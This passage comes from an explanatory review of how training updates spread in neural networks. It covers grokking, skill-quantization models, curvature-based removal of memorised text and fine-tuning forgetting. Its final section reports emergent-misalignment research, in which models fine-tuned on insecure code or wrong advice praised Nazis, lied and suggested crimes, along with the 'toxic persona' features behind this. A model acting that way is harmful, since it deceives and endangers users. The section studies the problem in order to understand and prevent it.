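- **Efficiency.** They trained some networks on random answers, which a network can only memorise, and others on enough data that nearly all of their output came from the trigonometric rule. Memorising networks needed larger weights to reach the same scores as the dataset grew. Networks that used the rule did not.
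- **Ungrokking.** They trained a network on all the pairs until it had learned the rule, then continued training on a small subset. Below a certain size of subset, test accuracy fell sharply to almost zero. As predicted, the strength of the weight decay made no difference to the final accuracy. The researchers found the same pattern on many other tasks.
- **Semi-grokking.** Near the critical size, a network might end up with a mixture of both circuits. The researchers ran 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, somewhat above their estimate of the critical size. At least six ended with clearly partial generalisation, and one of them reached a test accuracy of 83%.

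Ungrokking is the most convincing of these results because few other explanations of grokking would predict it. It is also an unusual kind of forgetting, since networks normally forget after training on new data. Here the researchers only removed examples, and the network lost the rule even though none of the remaining examples contradicted it.

Nanda and colleagues found that their networks for addition modulo 53 generalised only with weight decay five times stronger, which appears to conflict with the prediction about weight decay. The two are compatible if the networks with weaker weight decay would have generalised with more training.

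#### Grokking without weight decay

The main weakness of the efficiency argument is that grokking can happen without weight decay, as it did in Power and colleagues' million-step run. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent itself may have an effect similar to weight decay, but weaker.

Some networks seem to need weight decay more than others. Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only with some form of regularisation (any method that discourages overfitting), though randomly switching off neurons during training worked in place of weight decay. Vaintrob calls it a myth that modular addition requires explicit regularisation. In experiments with Nina Rimsky, he found that well-designed networks often generalised quickly without it. Most of them did so before they had finished memorising, so they did not grok in Power and colleagues'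 sense.

The size of the starting weights may explain part of this variation. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, link grokking to the size of a network's weights. They produced it in tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic. A network that starts with small weights may already be close to an efficient solution, and so need less weight decay to reach it.

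### What grokking does not show about single updates

The standard experiments don't establish that updates are local while a network memorises and become diffuse when it groks.

In many of these experiments, every weight update combines the effects of hundreds or thousands of examples. Nanda and colleagues and Pearce and colleagues used the whole training set for each update, and Power and colleagues usually used batches of up to 512 equations.

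Grokking happens even in full-batch training, where every step includes every training example, so it does not require the network to forget some examples while it trains on others. To explain grokking, Pope suggested that steps on other examples gradually damage a memorised answer, and Kaarel suggested that a step on one input may break the circuit that memorises another. Such damage may well speed up grokking in small batches.

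More generally, accuracy and loss curves don't measure how far an update spreads. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports grokking in linear regression. Training doesn't change the tangent kernel of a linear model, so a step on one input has the same relative effect on the output at another before, during and after the transition. Generalisation can therefore arrive late even though the reach of individual updates hasn't changed.

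The name "grokking" may also cover several different processes. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) shows a delayed drop in test error in a linear network that cannot memorise its training data.

Studies of the tangent kernel come closest to measuring the effects of single examples during the transition. According to the review in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026), Lin found in 2025 that in networks trained on modular arithmetic, the kernel's main directions line up with the wave features, and that this alignment changes during grokking. Zheng and colleagues found in 2024 that the kernel changes substantially before test accuracy improves. Both results fit the 113-pair illustration, in which the kernel comes to depend on the sum. But they describe the kernel as a whole, not how many answers one step changes.

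A direct test would take little compute. Researchers could save a network at several points in training, train each saved copy for one step on a single pair, and compare the changes on pairs with the same sum, pairs that share a number with it, and all other pairs. If the network learns as the illustration suggests, the effect on pairs with the same sum should grow during circuit formation, well before the jump in test accuracy. The researchers would need to report relative changes because Nanda and colleagues' finished network had a loss of only 0.00000024, so a plain gradient step on almost any pair would barely change its output.

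### Grokking in language models

Language models are usually trained on most of their text only about once, so researchers can't simply compare examples repeated many times in training with examples that never appeared. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) instead compares grammar questions whose key phrase appeared in the training text with those whose key phrase did not.

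Each question paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model passed if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability. A question counted as "exposed" if either "this sketch" or "this sketches" appeared word for word in the text used for the first 2,000 training steps.

In models with 60 million weights, accuracy reached 80% on exposed questions 100 to 900 steps earlier than on the others for five kinds of grammar, while a sixth showed no delay. Models with 35 million and 130 million weights generally showed the same order. The models seem to have learned the grammar of familiar phrases first and extended it to new ones later, though the delay was far shorter than in Power and colleagues' experiment.

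Word frequency may account for some of the delay. A phrase that appears in the training text probably contains more common words than one that doesn't, and sentences with common words may be easier. Muckatira and colleagues found no delay when they divided the questions randomly into groups of the same sizes, which rules out group size as the cause but not word frequency.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied a much larger model, OLMoE, which has seven billion weights. They counted a training text as memorised once its loss had become low and stayed low, and they matched groups of texts with similar benchmark questions. The model memorised different groups at different times, and its performance on the matching questions improved only later. This delay was longer for groups that took longer to memorise.

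Muckatira and colleagues criticise this evidence because Li and colleagues defined grokking by training loss alone and fine-tuned each saved copy of the model before testing it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss on a text can become low before the model has trained on it. The low loss then reflects some generalisation from other texts.

Their measurements inside the model are more relevant to the reach of updates. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. After the loss on a group of texts had levelled off, the model increasingly used the same experts for different texts in the group. An update to an expert can directly affect only the inputs that use it, so more sharing should make updates more diffuse, though Li and colleagues did not check this by measuring the effects of single updates.

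The overlap between texts correlated closely with benchmark accuracy in mathematics, code, common sense and science (absolute correlations of 0.93 to 0.98). But these correlations come from at most ten saved copies of the model, and any two quantities that change steadily during training would be strongly correlated. The sharing of experts between texts increased most in the early layers and less in the later ones, and it decreased in the final layer. Updates could therefore become more diffuse in the early layers and more local in the final one.

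## What lies between memorising single items and learning general rules?

Much of what a network learns lies between a single memorised answer and a rule such as modular addition. For example, a language model that learns to continue a numbered list can use that skill on many texts, though not on most. Vaintrob suggested that local and diffuse learning form a spectrum. Evidence on how many inputs each skill serves supports this, though most of it comes from small models or artificial data. Within the network, rarely used and widely used skills depend partly on different combinations of weights, but ordinary training doesn't put them in separate neurons.

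### Skills in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, describe a network's abilities as a collection of "quanta", or indivisible skills and pieces of knowledge. Their model makes three assumptions:

1. A prediction problem breaks down into discrete skills, each of which a network either has or hasn't learned.
2. Some skills reduce the loss more than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first.
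3. The frequency with which predictions call on each skill follows a power law.

For a language model, a sample is one token to predict, together with the text before it. Suppose each sample depends on a single skill, and the skill of rank $k$ serves a share $p_k$ of the samples:

$$p_k=\frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

The constant $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ makes the shares add up to 1. If learning a skill lowers the loss on its samples from $b$ to $a$, a network that has learned the first $n$ skills has an average loss of

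$$L_n=\sum_{k\le n}a\,p_k+\sum_{k>n}b\,p_k\;\approx\;a+\frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

The excess loss, meaning the loss above the minimum $a$, therefore falls as a power of the number of skills. If every skill takes up the same number of weights, it also falls as a power of the size of the network, as researchers have found for real language models. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, a dataset of $D$ samples is enough to learn a number of skills roughly proportional to $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$, so the excess loss falls as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$.

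Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. Each input named a subtask and contained 100 random bits, and the network had to work out whether three particular bits included an odd number of 1s. The $k$th most common subtask appeared with a frequency proportional to $k^{-1.4}$. The networks learned each subtask fairly abruptly, roughly from most to least common, while the average loss fell smoothly. The problem was designed to satisfy the model's assumptions, so the result shows that the mechanism can work but not that language is like this.

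### Counting skills or counting samples

Under the quantization model, learning can look local or diffuse depending on whether one counts skills or training samples, because most skills are narrow but a randomly chosen sample probably uses a broad one. Suppose a network has learned 10,000 skills, and the use of the $k$-th most used skill is proportional to $k^{-1.5}$. The ten most used skills then cover about 76% of all samples, while 9,948 of the 10,000 are each used in fewer than one sample in 1,000.

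The stage of training also matters, because a network that has already learned a skill gains little from further samples that use it. In the same example, once the network has learned the first 1,000 skills, it can still learn much from only 2.4% of samples. Each remaining skill is used in fewer than one sample in 80,000. The network would therefore learn mostly broad skills early in training and mostly narrow ones later, even though the data stay the same. Adam's rescaling could weaken this shift.

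### Looking for skills in a language model

To look for skills in real text, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model, with 19 million weights outside its embeddings, already predicted confidently and correctly. They calculated the gradient of the loss for each token and used a clustering algorithm to group tokens whose gradients pointed in similar directions. Their measure of similarity was the cosine version of stiffness, converted into an angle. A small step on one token in a tight cluster would therefore tend to lower the loss on the others.

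With 400 clusters, many had an obvious theme. One contained numbers that continued a sequence, so the tokens to predict differed but the skill was the same. In most clusters, the token to predict was the same each time, usually for the same reason. Kim and colleagues found that gradients can align because answers share a form, which is a reason to interpret these clusters cautiously. Two samples with the same correct token push the output layer in similar directions whatever the context.

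The sizes of the clusters give a rough estimate of how quickly use falls with rank. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000, with an uncertainty they put at 0.2 or more. The quantization model predicts −1.083, because the loss of the first six Pythia models scales as their size to the power −0.083. The measurement is consistent with this prediction, but also with many other values.

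That uncertainty greatly affects estimates of whether most samples use broad skills. The table shows the results of the formula for $p_k$ for three exponents, assuming an unlimited number of increasingly rare skills.

| How use falls with rank | Samples covered by the ten most used skills | Samples covered by skills that each serve more than 1 in 1,000 | Skills needed to cover three-quarters of samples |
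|---|---|---|---|
| $k^{-1.5}$ (the example above) | 76% | 89% | 9 |
| $k^{-1.24}$ (from gradient clusters) | 50% | 69% | about 185 |
| $k^{-1.083}$ (from the loss of larger models) | 22% | 32% | about 10 million |

With the last exponent, about two-thirds of samples depend on skills used in fewer than one sample in 1,000, so most updates would strengthen narrow skills. The clustering experiment can't show whether this is true, because 10,000 tokens are far too few to reveal skills that rare.

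#### One skill per token or several

The assumption that each sample depends on one skill is probably wrong for language. Michaud and colleagues borrow terms from genetics, calling a sample "monogenic" if it depends on one skill and "polygenic" if it depends on several. If larger models simply have more skills, the loss on a monogenic token should drop once, at the size where models acquire the relevant skill. Some tokens behaved this way, but the loss on most tokens fell at several model sizes.

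If most tokens are polygenic, a single update can have both narrow and broad effects. A training step on a French sentence about Napoleon might slightly improve predictions on all French text, through spelling and grammar, and improve them more on the few texts about Napoleon. The size of the effect on each input would then matter as much as the number of inputs affected.

Michaud and colleagues think their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete. The gradual improvement on most tokens could come from many small skills, or there may be no separate skills. They also had only one training run for each model size, so some of the sudden drops in loss may be noise.

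### Clusters within clusters

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) offers a reason why skills might vary so much in breadth, based on the shape of the data. It models all possible inputs as points on a grid with many dimensions. Two neighbouring points are linked if the same function gives the right answer at both. Chains of links form clusters, and a network that learns the function for a cluster can use it throughout that cluster. A point with no links can only be memorised.

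This definition of a cluster depends on the task, not on the network's updates, so it avoids the circularity described in the first section. But nobody can list the links for a real dataset, so Brill assumes that they are random and takes the cluster sizes from percolation theory, the branch of physics that studies randomly linked grids. When links are scarce, all clusters are small. Above a density called the percolation threshold, one giant cluster contains most of the linked points. At the threshold there are clusters of every size, and in six or more dimensions the number of clusters of size $s$ falls as $s^{-5/2}$.

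Brill argues that useful datasets are probably close to the threshold, because data far below it are almost random and leave little to generalise. Far above it, a single function depends on very many input dimensions, which makes it very hard to learn. This is a plausible argument about which problems people choose to work on, but Brill does not measure the clusters in any natural dataset.

At the threshold, the share of points that lie in clusters of size $s$ or more is about $s^{-1/2}$, so roughly 10% of points lie in clusters of at least 100, and 1% in clusters of at least 10,000. Only about one cluster in 1,000 has at least 100 points. As in the quantization model, the result depends on whether one counts points or clusters, but here small clusters contain most of the points as well as being the most numerous.

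Brill ranks the clusters by size and reaches a different conclusion: the size of the cluster at rank $k$ falls as $k^{-2}$, which would put about 94% of all points in the ten largest clusters. This appears to be a mistake, because the derivation uses the share of points in clusters above a given size instead of the number of such clusters. Counting clusters gives a much slower decline, $k^{-2/3}$, and the largest clusters then hold a shrinking share of the data as the dataset grows. Brill's simulations would not reveal the problem because they grow each cluster from a starting point, which selects large clusters more often than a simple count would.

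#### Groups of many sizes for the same input

In the newest version of the model, each cluster also splits into smaller ones. *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability* (Brill and Carlson, 2026) builds a cluster by adding its links one at a time in random order. Each link joins two groups of points into a larger group, and each new group gets its own hidden variable with a random value. The correct answer for a point is the sum of the values of all the groups that contain it, divided by a factor that keeps the answers on the same scale.

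One of their datasets is a single cluster of 200,000 points. On average, a point in a cluster of size $s$ belongs to about $\sqrt{\pi s/2}$ groups, or about 560 here. These groups range in size from a few points to the whole cluster. A network that learns the value of one group improves its answers for every point in that group, so no natural boundary separates learning about a few points from learning about all of them.

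Brill and Carlson trained networks on this dataset and on one with many clusters. On the single cluster, a linear regression on the inputs explained 51% of the variation in the answers, while the network and a method that copies the answer of the nearest known point each explained 94%. A purely local method can therefore match the network on such data, though this doesn't show that the network's own updates are local.

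They then tested whether the network's activations contained the hidden values. Linear formulas recovered the values more accurately from the activations than from the raw inputs, and the advantage was greatest for values that affected few points. The networks therefore represented groups of many sizes. However, the tests excluded groups of fewer than 150 points, and the dataset with many clusters left out clusters of fewer than 500 points, which by the formula above would contain more than 90% of all points. The experiment is therefore evidence about the middle and upper parts of the spectrum, but not about points that a network can hardly learn except one by one.

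The model also leaves out the most diffuse kind of learning. *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice* (Brill, 2025) excludes mathematical operations such as modular addition, because logic determines their structure and a random grid can't represent it. Brill treats the sharp borders between clusters as an approximation and suggests that links of varying strength would describe many real concepts better.

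### Ordering weights by loss curvature

If some skills are used on more inputs than others, a trained network's weights might reflect this. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for evidence of this by measuring how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in different directions.

The loss on a single memorised example is sharply curved, since a small change to the relevant weights is enough to destroy the memory. Merullo and colleagues nevertheless associate memorisation with the flattest directions, because they average the curvature over many examples.

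Suppose a network has memorised each of 1,000 examples using a different direction in weight space. Along each of these directions, the loss's curvature is 100 for one example and 0 for the other 999, so the average is 0.1. The network also has a shared direction, along which the curvature is 1 for every example. Each memorised example's own direction is therefore 100 times as sharp as the shared one when measured on that example alone, but only a tenth as sharp when averaged over all the examples.

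This average is closely related to the reach of an update. Merullo and colleagues estimate curvature from the Fisher information matrix $F$. Along a direction $d$ of length 1, the curvature is

$$d^\top F\,d=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\cdot d\big)^2\Big]$$

where $y$ is an answer drawn from the model's own predictions. Moving the weights a small distance $\varepsilon$ along $d$ changes the log-probability of $y$ by about $\varepsilon$ times the expression in the inner brackets. Average curvature is therefore the mean squared effect of such a movement on the model's predictions. Like the total change defined in the first section, it doesn't show how the effect is spread over different inputs.

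The full matrix would be far too large to calculate, so Merullo and colleagues use an approximation called K-FAC, a relative of the EK-FAC method used for influence functions. It works on one weight matrix $W$ at a time:

1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens, and record which activations entering $W$ tend to occur together and which gradients leaving it do.
2. Find the main directions in each record, $v_j$ for the activations and $u_i$ for the gradients, with strengths $\mu_j$ and $\lambda_i$.
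3. Split $W$ into components, one for each pair of directions, and give each the estimated curvature $\lambda_i\mu_j$.
4. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and set the others to zero.

This edit changed three of the 32 layers of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data, and kept 60% of the total curvature in each edited matrix.

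### What removing the flat components does

The edit removed most of the model's ability to recite memorised text. Before the edit, the model continued nearly all of a set of memorised training passages word for word for 48 tokens. Afterwards, it did so for 3.4% of them and completed only 16.1% of a set of famous quotations it had previously memorised. After a competing method, which learns from examples which weights to switch off, the model could still recite 6.0% of the passages and 60.0% of the quotations.

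Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Type of task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The second and third rows are useful to compare because they include two forms of the same benchmark, TriviaQA. The model could still find an answer in a text, so its performance on factual questions fell mainly because it had lost knowledge, not because it failed to understand the questions.

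Accuracy fell more on rarer kinds of fact. It fell by 78% relative to the original model on the chief executives of companies, but hardly changed on the largest cities of countries. Merullo and colleagues estimated how common each kind of fact is indirectly, using an earlier OLMo model, so the ranking is approximate. The pattern fits the idea that curvature partly reflects how often the model uses a piece of knowledge.

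A cleaner test used an image classifier trained on ImageNet with random labels on 10% of the pictures, which it could only memorise. The edit reduced the share of these pictures given their random label from 81.6% to 3.5%, and raised the share given their true label from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new pictures also rose, from 67.0% to 71.7%. The network had evidently learned general features that applied to the mislabelled pictures, but the memorised labels had been overriding them.

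#### Why arithmetic suffers

Arithmetic's closeness to recitation is surprising because addition follows a rule that covers every pair of numbers. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same correct working as the original, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a summary by Goodfire, where the research was done, compares the model's arithmetic with people's reliance on memorised multiplication tables.

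One possible explanation is that the model has memorised sums. Another is that it has a precise general method for addition that relies on rarely used directions. Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open. The second is compatible with the edit because K-FAC averages over ordinary text, in which few tokens are the answers to sums, so a rule that is general within arithmetic can still have low average curvature. A component's position on the curvature spectrum therefore shows how much it matters across typical text, but is little evidence of whether the model calculates an answer or looks it up.

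#### How clean is the separation?

The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity rose from 19.0 to 22.8, so the flat components had helped somewhat there too. Memorised passages were used to choose which layers to edit and how strongly, although calculating the curvature doesn't require knowing which passages are memorised.

Curvature may not be essential either. Singular value decomposition, a standard method, ranks components by their size in the weight matrix and ignores the loss. Removing components by this ranking worked about as well on the 7B model, leaving 3.0% of the passages and 17.5% of the quotations at a slightly lower perplexity. Curvature did better on images and on a smaller language model, where 27.7% of the quotations survived, compared with 39.6% for singular value decomposition. The evidence that one can suppress recitation while preserving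 reasoning is therefore stronger than the evidence that curvature is the best way to find the right components.

### When memorised text depends on general ability

Random labels and random strings may be unusually easy to remove because they have little in common with anything else a network learns. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) compared random strings with natural text. They trained small language models on 20,000 short children's stories plus 100 stories that appeared 128 times each. In a second version, they attached a random sequence of tokens to each repeated story.

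They then used two methods to search for the neurons responsible for the memorised text, and switched those neurons off. With both methods, switching off the neurons for the natural stories harmed the model's predictions on new stories more than switching off those for the random sequences. The loss on repeated stories and on new ones had also fallen together during training, with no separate phase of memorisation.

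Ghosal and colleagues use the term "mechanistic entanglement" for memorisation that relies on a model's general features. A model that already predicts stories well needs only small adjustments to recite one, and these can use its existing features for stories in general. They prove that, in a simplified linear network, gradient descent does not converge to a solution that stores the memorised example separately. This is because gradient descent tends towards small weights in this setting, and reusing strong existing features takes less weight than building new ones. The proof relies on specific assumptions about the data, so it shows how entanglement can arise but not how common it is in large models.

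#### Forcing a separation

One remedy is to decide in advance where memorised text should go. Ghosal and colleagues tried this by letting repeated stories change only one set of neurons in the feedforward layers and all other stories change only the rest. The model learned more slowly and predicted new stories worse, because no neurons learned from all the data. Removing the neurons reserved for memorisation made those predictions even worse.

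The second failure shows that an update's effects can spread beyond the weights it changes. Even if an update changes only the reserved neurons, those neurons still contribute to the output while the model trains on other text. They therefore alter the errors on that text, which changes the later updates to every other neuron.

In their own method, memorisation sinks, all sequences share 70% of the neurons in each feedforward layer. The other 30% form a pool of sinks, and each sequence activates the same selection from this pool every time it appears in training. In the shared neurons, updates from other sequences partly erase a memorised sequence between repetitions, while general patterns grow stronger with every sequence. Each sink is active less often, so other sequences disturb it less and the memory builds up there.

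After training, the researchers removed the whole pool, which raised the loss on the repeated stories from almost zero to about 66% of the loss of a model that hadn't memorised them. Predictions on new stories were about as good as after ordinary training. In models of 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, trained mostly on general web text, the method closed at least half the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones.

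Entanglement therefore results partly from how developers usually train networks. The sinks work for much the same reason that sparse firing made updates local in the random ReLU network. The method worked less well when each sequence switched on 70% of the pool instead of 30%. It also relies on each repeated text having a consistent label. It still worked when up to 10% of repetitions had inconsistent labels, but at 50% it isolated the memorised stories less effectively.

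### Skills that share neurons

Entanglement also occurs between general skills. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) wanted to turn a broad network into a small specialised one by removing unneeded neurons. They extended the earlier 500-subtask problem so that some tasks combined others. The quantization model does not allow for such combinations because it treats skills as independent.

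In one experiment, each of four simple tasks was to determine whether four particular bits contained an odd number of 1s. A fifth task was to determine the same for all 16 bits. Of 40 networks trained on all five tasks, 27 learned the combined task. None of 40 networks trained only on the combined task learned it, even after five times as many examples of it. A network can solve the combined task by first finding the four simple answers, but it seems unable to discover those steps from the combined task alone.

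Learning one skill can therefore make another learnable, but measuring the effect of a single update would not reveal this. An update on a simple task might barely change the network's answers to the combined task, yet still build part of what the network later needs to solve it. Michaud and colleagues note that the task is contrived and that the effect may be weaker on real problems.

They then trained networks on two separate families of tasks and removed as many neurons as they could without losing the ability to do the first family. In many networks, a little retraining recovered some of the ability to do the second, so the two families had shared neurons. The amount of sharing varied with the random starting weights. When they trained a network only on the first family's combined task and added a penalty that pushed whole groups of weights towards zero, the network permanently lost the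 ability to do the second family.

Michaud and colleagues got similar results when they tried to keep only Llama-3.2-1B's ability to predict Python code. After some further training, removing neurons at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least important for Python. This may be because the model has no distinct set of Python neurons, but the further training could also have repaired either kind of damage. The researchers accept that a better method of choosing neurons might have succeeded.

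Skills can share neurons and still be separable in the way Merullo and colleagues found, because each component in their work combines many weights. Suppose two skills depend on the same two weights, the first along the direction (1, 1) and the second along (1, −1). Setting either weight to zero damages both skills. But the two directions are perpendicular, so one can remove the first skill without affecting the second. The tangent kernel between the skills is also zero, so a small gradient step on one skill changes both weights but leaves the other skill unchanged.

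Ghosal and colleagues' proof describes a deeper overlap, in which a memorised example uses the same directions as general ability. No choice of components can then completely separate the two, and a step that strengthens the memory of one story also changes the model's predictions for others.

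## Why can narrow training change behaviour on unrelated inputs?

Fine-tuning a language model on one narrow kind of example can change its answers to unrelated questions, mainly because the examples share a small feature whose effect adds up over thousands of training steps. In the best-known case, a model learned to write insecure code and then gave malicious answers to everyday questions. How far such changes spread depends on the model, the data and the training method.

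### From one step to a whole run

In the first section's example of small effects adding up over a run, every step had the same size. Real steps shrink as a model fits its data, but the total effect on unrelated inputs can still be large. Suppose a linear model trains on $n$ examples, and a step on any one of them changes the output on every other input by a small fraction $\kappa$ of the change on the example itself. If training raises the output on all $n$ examples from 0 to 1, the output on an input outside the training data rises to

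$$\frac{n\kappa}{1+(n-1)\kappa}$$

When $\kappa$ is 0.01, training on one example raises the output on the other input to 0.01, training on 100 examples raises it to 0.50, and training on 6,000 raises it to 0.98.

In this model, each example's gradient combines a direction that all inputs share with a direction of its own. Every step moves the weights the same way along the shared direction, so these movements add up and affect all inputs. Movement along an example's own direction affects only that example. The shared part is a tenth of each gradient's length, but after training on 6,000 examples it accounts for 98% of the change even on the training examples.

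If half of the examples need a higher output and half need a lower one, the shared parts of their updates cancel and the model has to fit each example separately. A real network's kernel also changes during training, so the formula only roughly estimates how quickly small effects build up.

### The same documents are fragile whatever the model learns

*Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (Jin and Ren, 2024) measured how whole fine-tuning runs affect a model's performance on text it learned earlier. Jin and Ren fine-tuned a separate copy of each OLMo model on each of 85 tasks, such as answering questions, summarising and paraphrasing. They then recorded how much each copy's loss rose on about 140,000 documents from the original training data. This produced a table of about 12 million measurements for each model, with a row for each task and a column for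 each document.

The simplest description of such a table has one component:

$$z_{ij}\approx\alpha_i\beta_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the forgetting of document $j$ after the model learns task $i$, $\alpha_i$ is how much forgetting the task causes overall, and $\beta_j$ is how easily the document is forgotten. If this held exactly, the same documents would be forgotten most whatever the model learned, and the task would determine only the amount of forgetting. For example, suppose a summarising task raises the loss on two documents by 0.01 and 0.03. If a paraphrasing task raises the loss on the first by 0.02, it would have to raise the loss on the second by 0.06.

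One component explained more than half of the variance in the OLMo tables, and three explained about 69%. The extra components describe documents that the model forgets more after training on some tasks than on others. For instance, OLMo-7B forgot documents from the programming site Stack Overflow less after training on summarising tasks and more after training on certain paraphrasing tasks. Because the fit minimises squared error, it mostly reflects the tasks and documents with the most forgetting, and may describe milder forgetting less well.

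Similarity between a task and a document barely predicted forgetting. In OLMo-1B, the correlation with forgetting was −0.05 for shared words, 0.02 for similar internal representations and 0.06 for aligned gradients. This is consistent with the GPT-2 experiment, in which the model improved most on similar passages after a single step, because a training run can improve a model on similar text while making it worse on other text.

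Jin and Ren also tried to predict forgetting from the inner product of the run's total weight change and the document's gradient. For a small step, this first-order estimate predicts the change in loss almost perfectly. Over whole runs, its correlation with forgetting was −0.003, so the weights had evidently moved too far for the estimate to apply.

A likely reason is that a trained model's loss gradient on its old training data is small, so changes in that loss depend more on curvature. Curvature could also produce the one-component pattern. If different tasks move the weights different distances along the same direction, doubling the distance roughly quadruples the damage to every document. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test it.

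The pattern was less simple in newer and more capable models. With a smaller set of 19 tasks, three components explained more than 88% of the variance in the older Pythia and MPT models, about 75% in OLMo-7B and about 65% in OLMo2. Forgetting in the newer models therefore depends more on what they learn. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because each family's documents came from its own training data. Within a family, larger models needed about as many components as smaller ones, or more.

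A developer can use these regularities to predict forgetting. After fine-tuning an instruction-following version of OLMo on a new task, Jin and Ren measured forgetting on 30 old examples and predicted it for the rest. They scored predictions of which correct answers the model would lose using F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms. Their best method scored 58.2 out of 100, compared with 6.4 for guessing. But a simpler predictor that added one number for the task and one for the example scored 55.8, so most of the predictable forgetting did not depend on how the task and example were paired.

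Adding the documents with the highest predicted forgetting to the training data usually preserved old knowledge better than adding random ones, but adding documents chosen by their gradients did not.

### From insecure code to malicious advice

Narrow training can also create new behaviour. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 Python coding requests, each answered with code containing security flaws that the user had not requested and was not warned about. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment".

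*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control experiments that narrowed down the cause. In the first, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code. In the second, it gave the same insecure code, but the user had explicitly asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither model became broadly misaligned on the standard test questions. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, which also depended on what the user had asked for.

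Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They asked 44 questions and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 17.7% of the time after training on insecure code, and gave none after training on secure code.

Training on wrong advice in other fields had a larger effect. A model trained on subtly incorrect health advice, for example, gave misaligned answers 61.5% of the time. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on incorrect car-maintenance advice. When it was asked for ten ways to make money quickly, its first three suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money.

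#### A shared push towards bad characters

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find which internal features became more active after the harmful training. The feature with the strongest influence on misalignment responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so the researchers called it a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in the original model produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them.

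Their explanation is that a model learns from its original training text to imitate many kinds of characters. Making the model more like a character who gives bad advice lowers the loss on every harmful training example, but such a character also behaves badly on other subjects. This character corresponds to the shared direction in the linear model above.

The push from a single token can be tiny. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on openly malicious answers. They found the direction in the model's activations that separates malicious from benign answers, then measured how closely the training signal aligned with it. When they added only neutral prompts to the training data, the average cosine between the two was 0.0145. That is about the size of the cosine typically found between two random directions in the model's 3,584-dimensional activations.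 But random pushes would cancel over many tokens, and these did not.

Forcing the sign of this push during training made the model either more or less malicious, depending on the sign, which suggests that the push matters. Grant and colleagues conclude that it is only part of the mechanism. Their training data was also malicious throughout, so the experiment shows how such a trait builds up but not why narrow data produces it.

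### Is the broad change easier to learn than the narrow one?

A model could in principle learn to give bad medical advice and stay harmless on every other subject. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Anna Soligo and colleagues argue that this narrow solution exists, but that the general solution, giving harmful answers on many subjects, is more efficient and more stable, so training finds it more easily.

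Suppose training can make harmful medical answers more likely by strengthening either a general feature for harmful advice or one specific to medicine. If the output is three times as sensitive to the general feature's weight as to the medical feature's, a gradient step moves the general feature's weight three times as far, and each unit of movement has three times the effect. The general feature then accounts for 90% of the change. Producing the same change through the medical feature alone would take three times as much weight movement as through the general feature alone. This efficiency argument resembles the one for grokking, in which a general rule replaces memorised answers because it needs smaller weights.

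In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for training runs that happened to reach a narrower solution. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice, varying how the learning rate rose and fell. A run with a narrower solution would produce a model that fit the training data at least as well as another run's model but behaved better on other questions.

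The experiment produced no clear example. On sets of at least 200 questions, the largest advantage of this kind was about 2 to 4 points out of 100. How well a run fitted the financial data largely determined how harmful its answers were on other subjects. This is consistent with the claim that the broad solution is easier to reach, but changing the learning-rate schedule is a mild intervention, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the training objective penalised changes on other subjects.

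#### The original model and the training data

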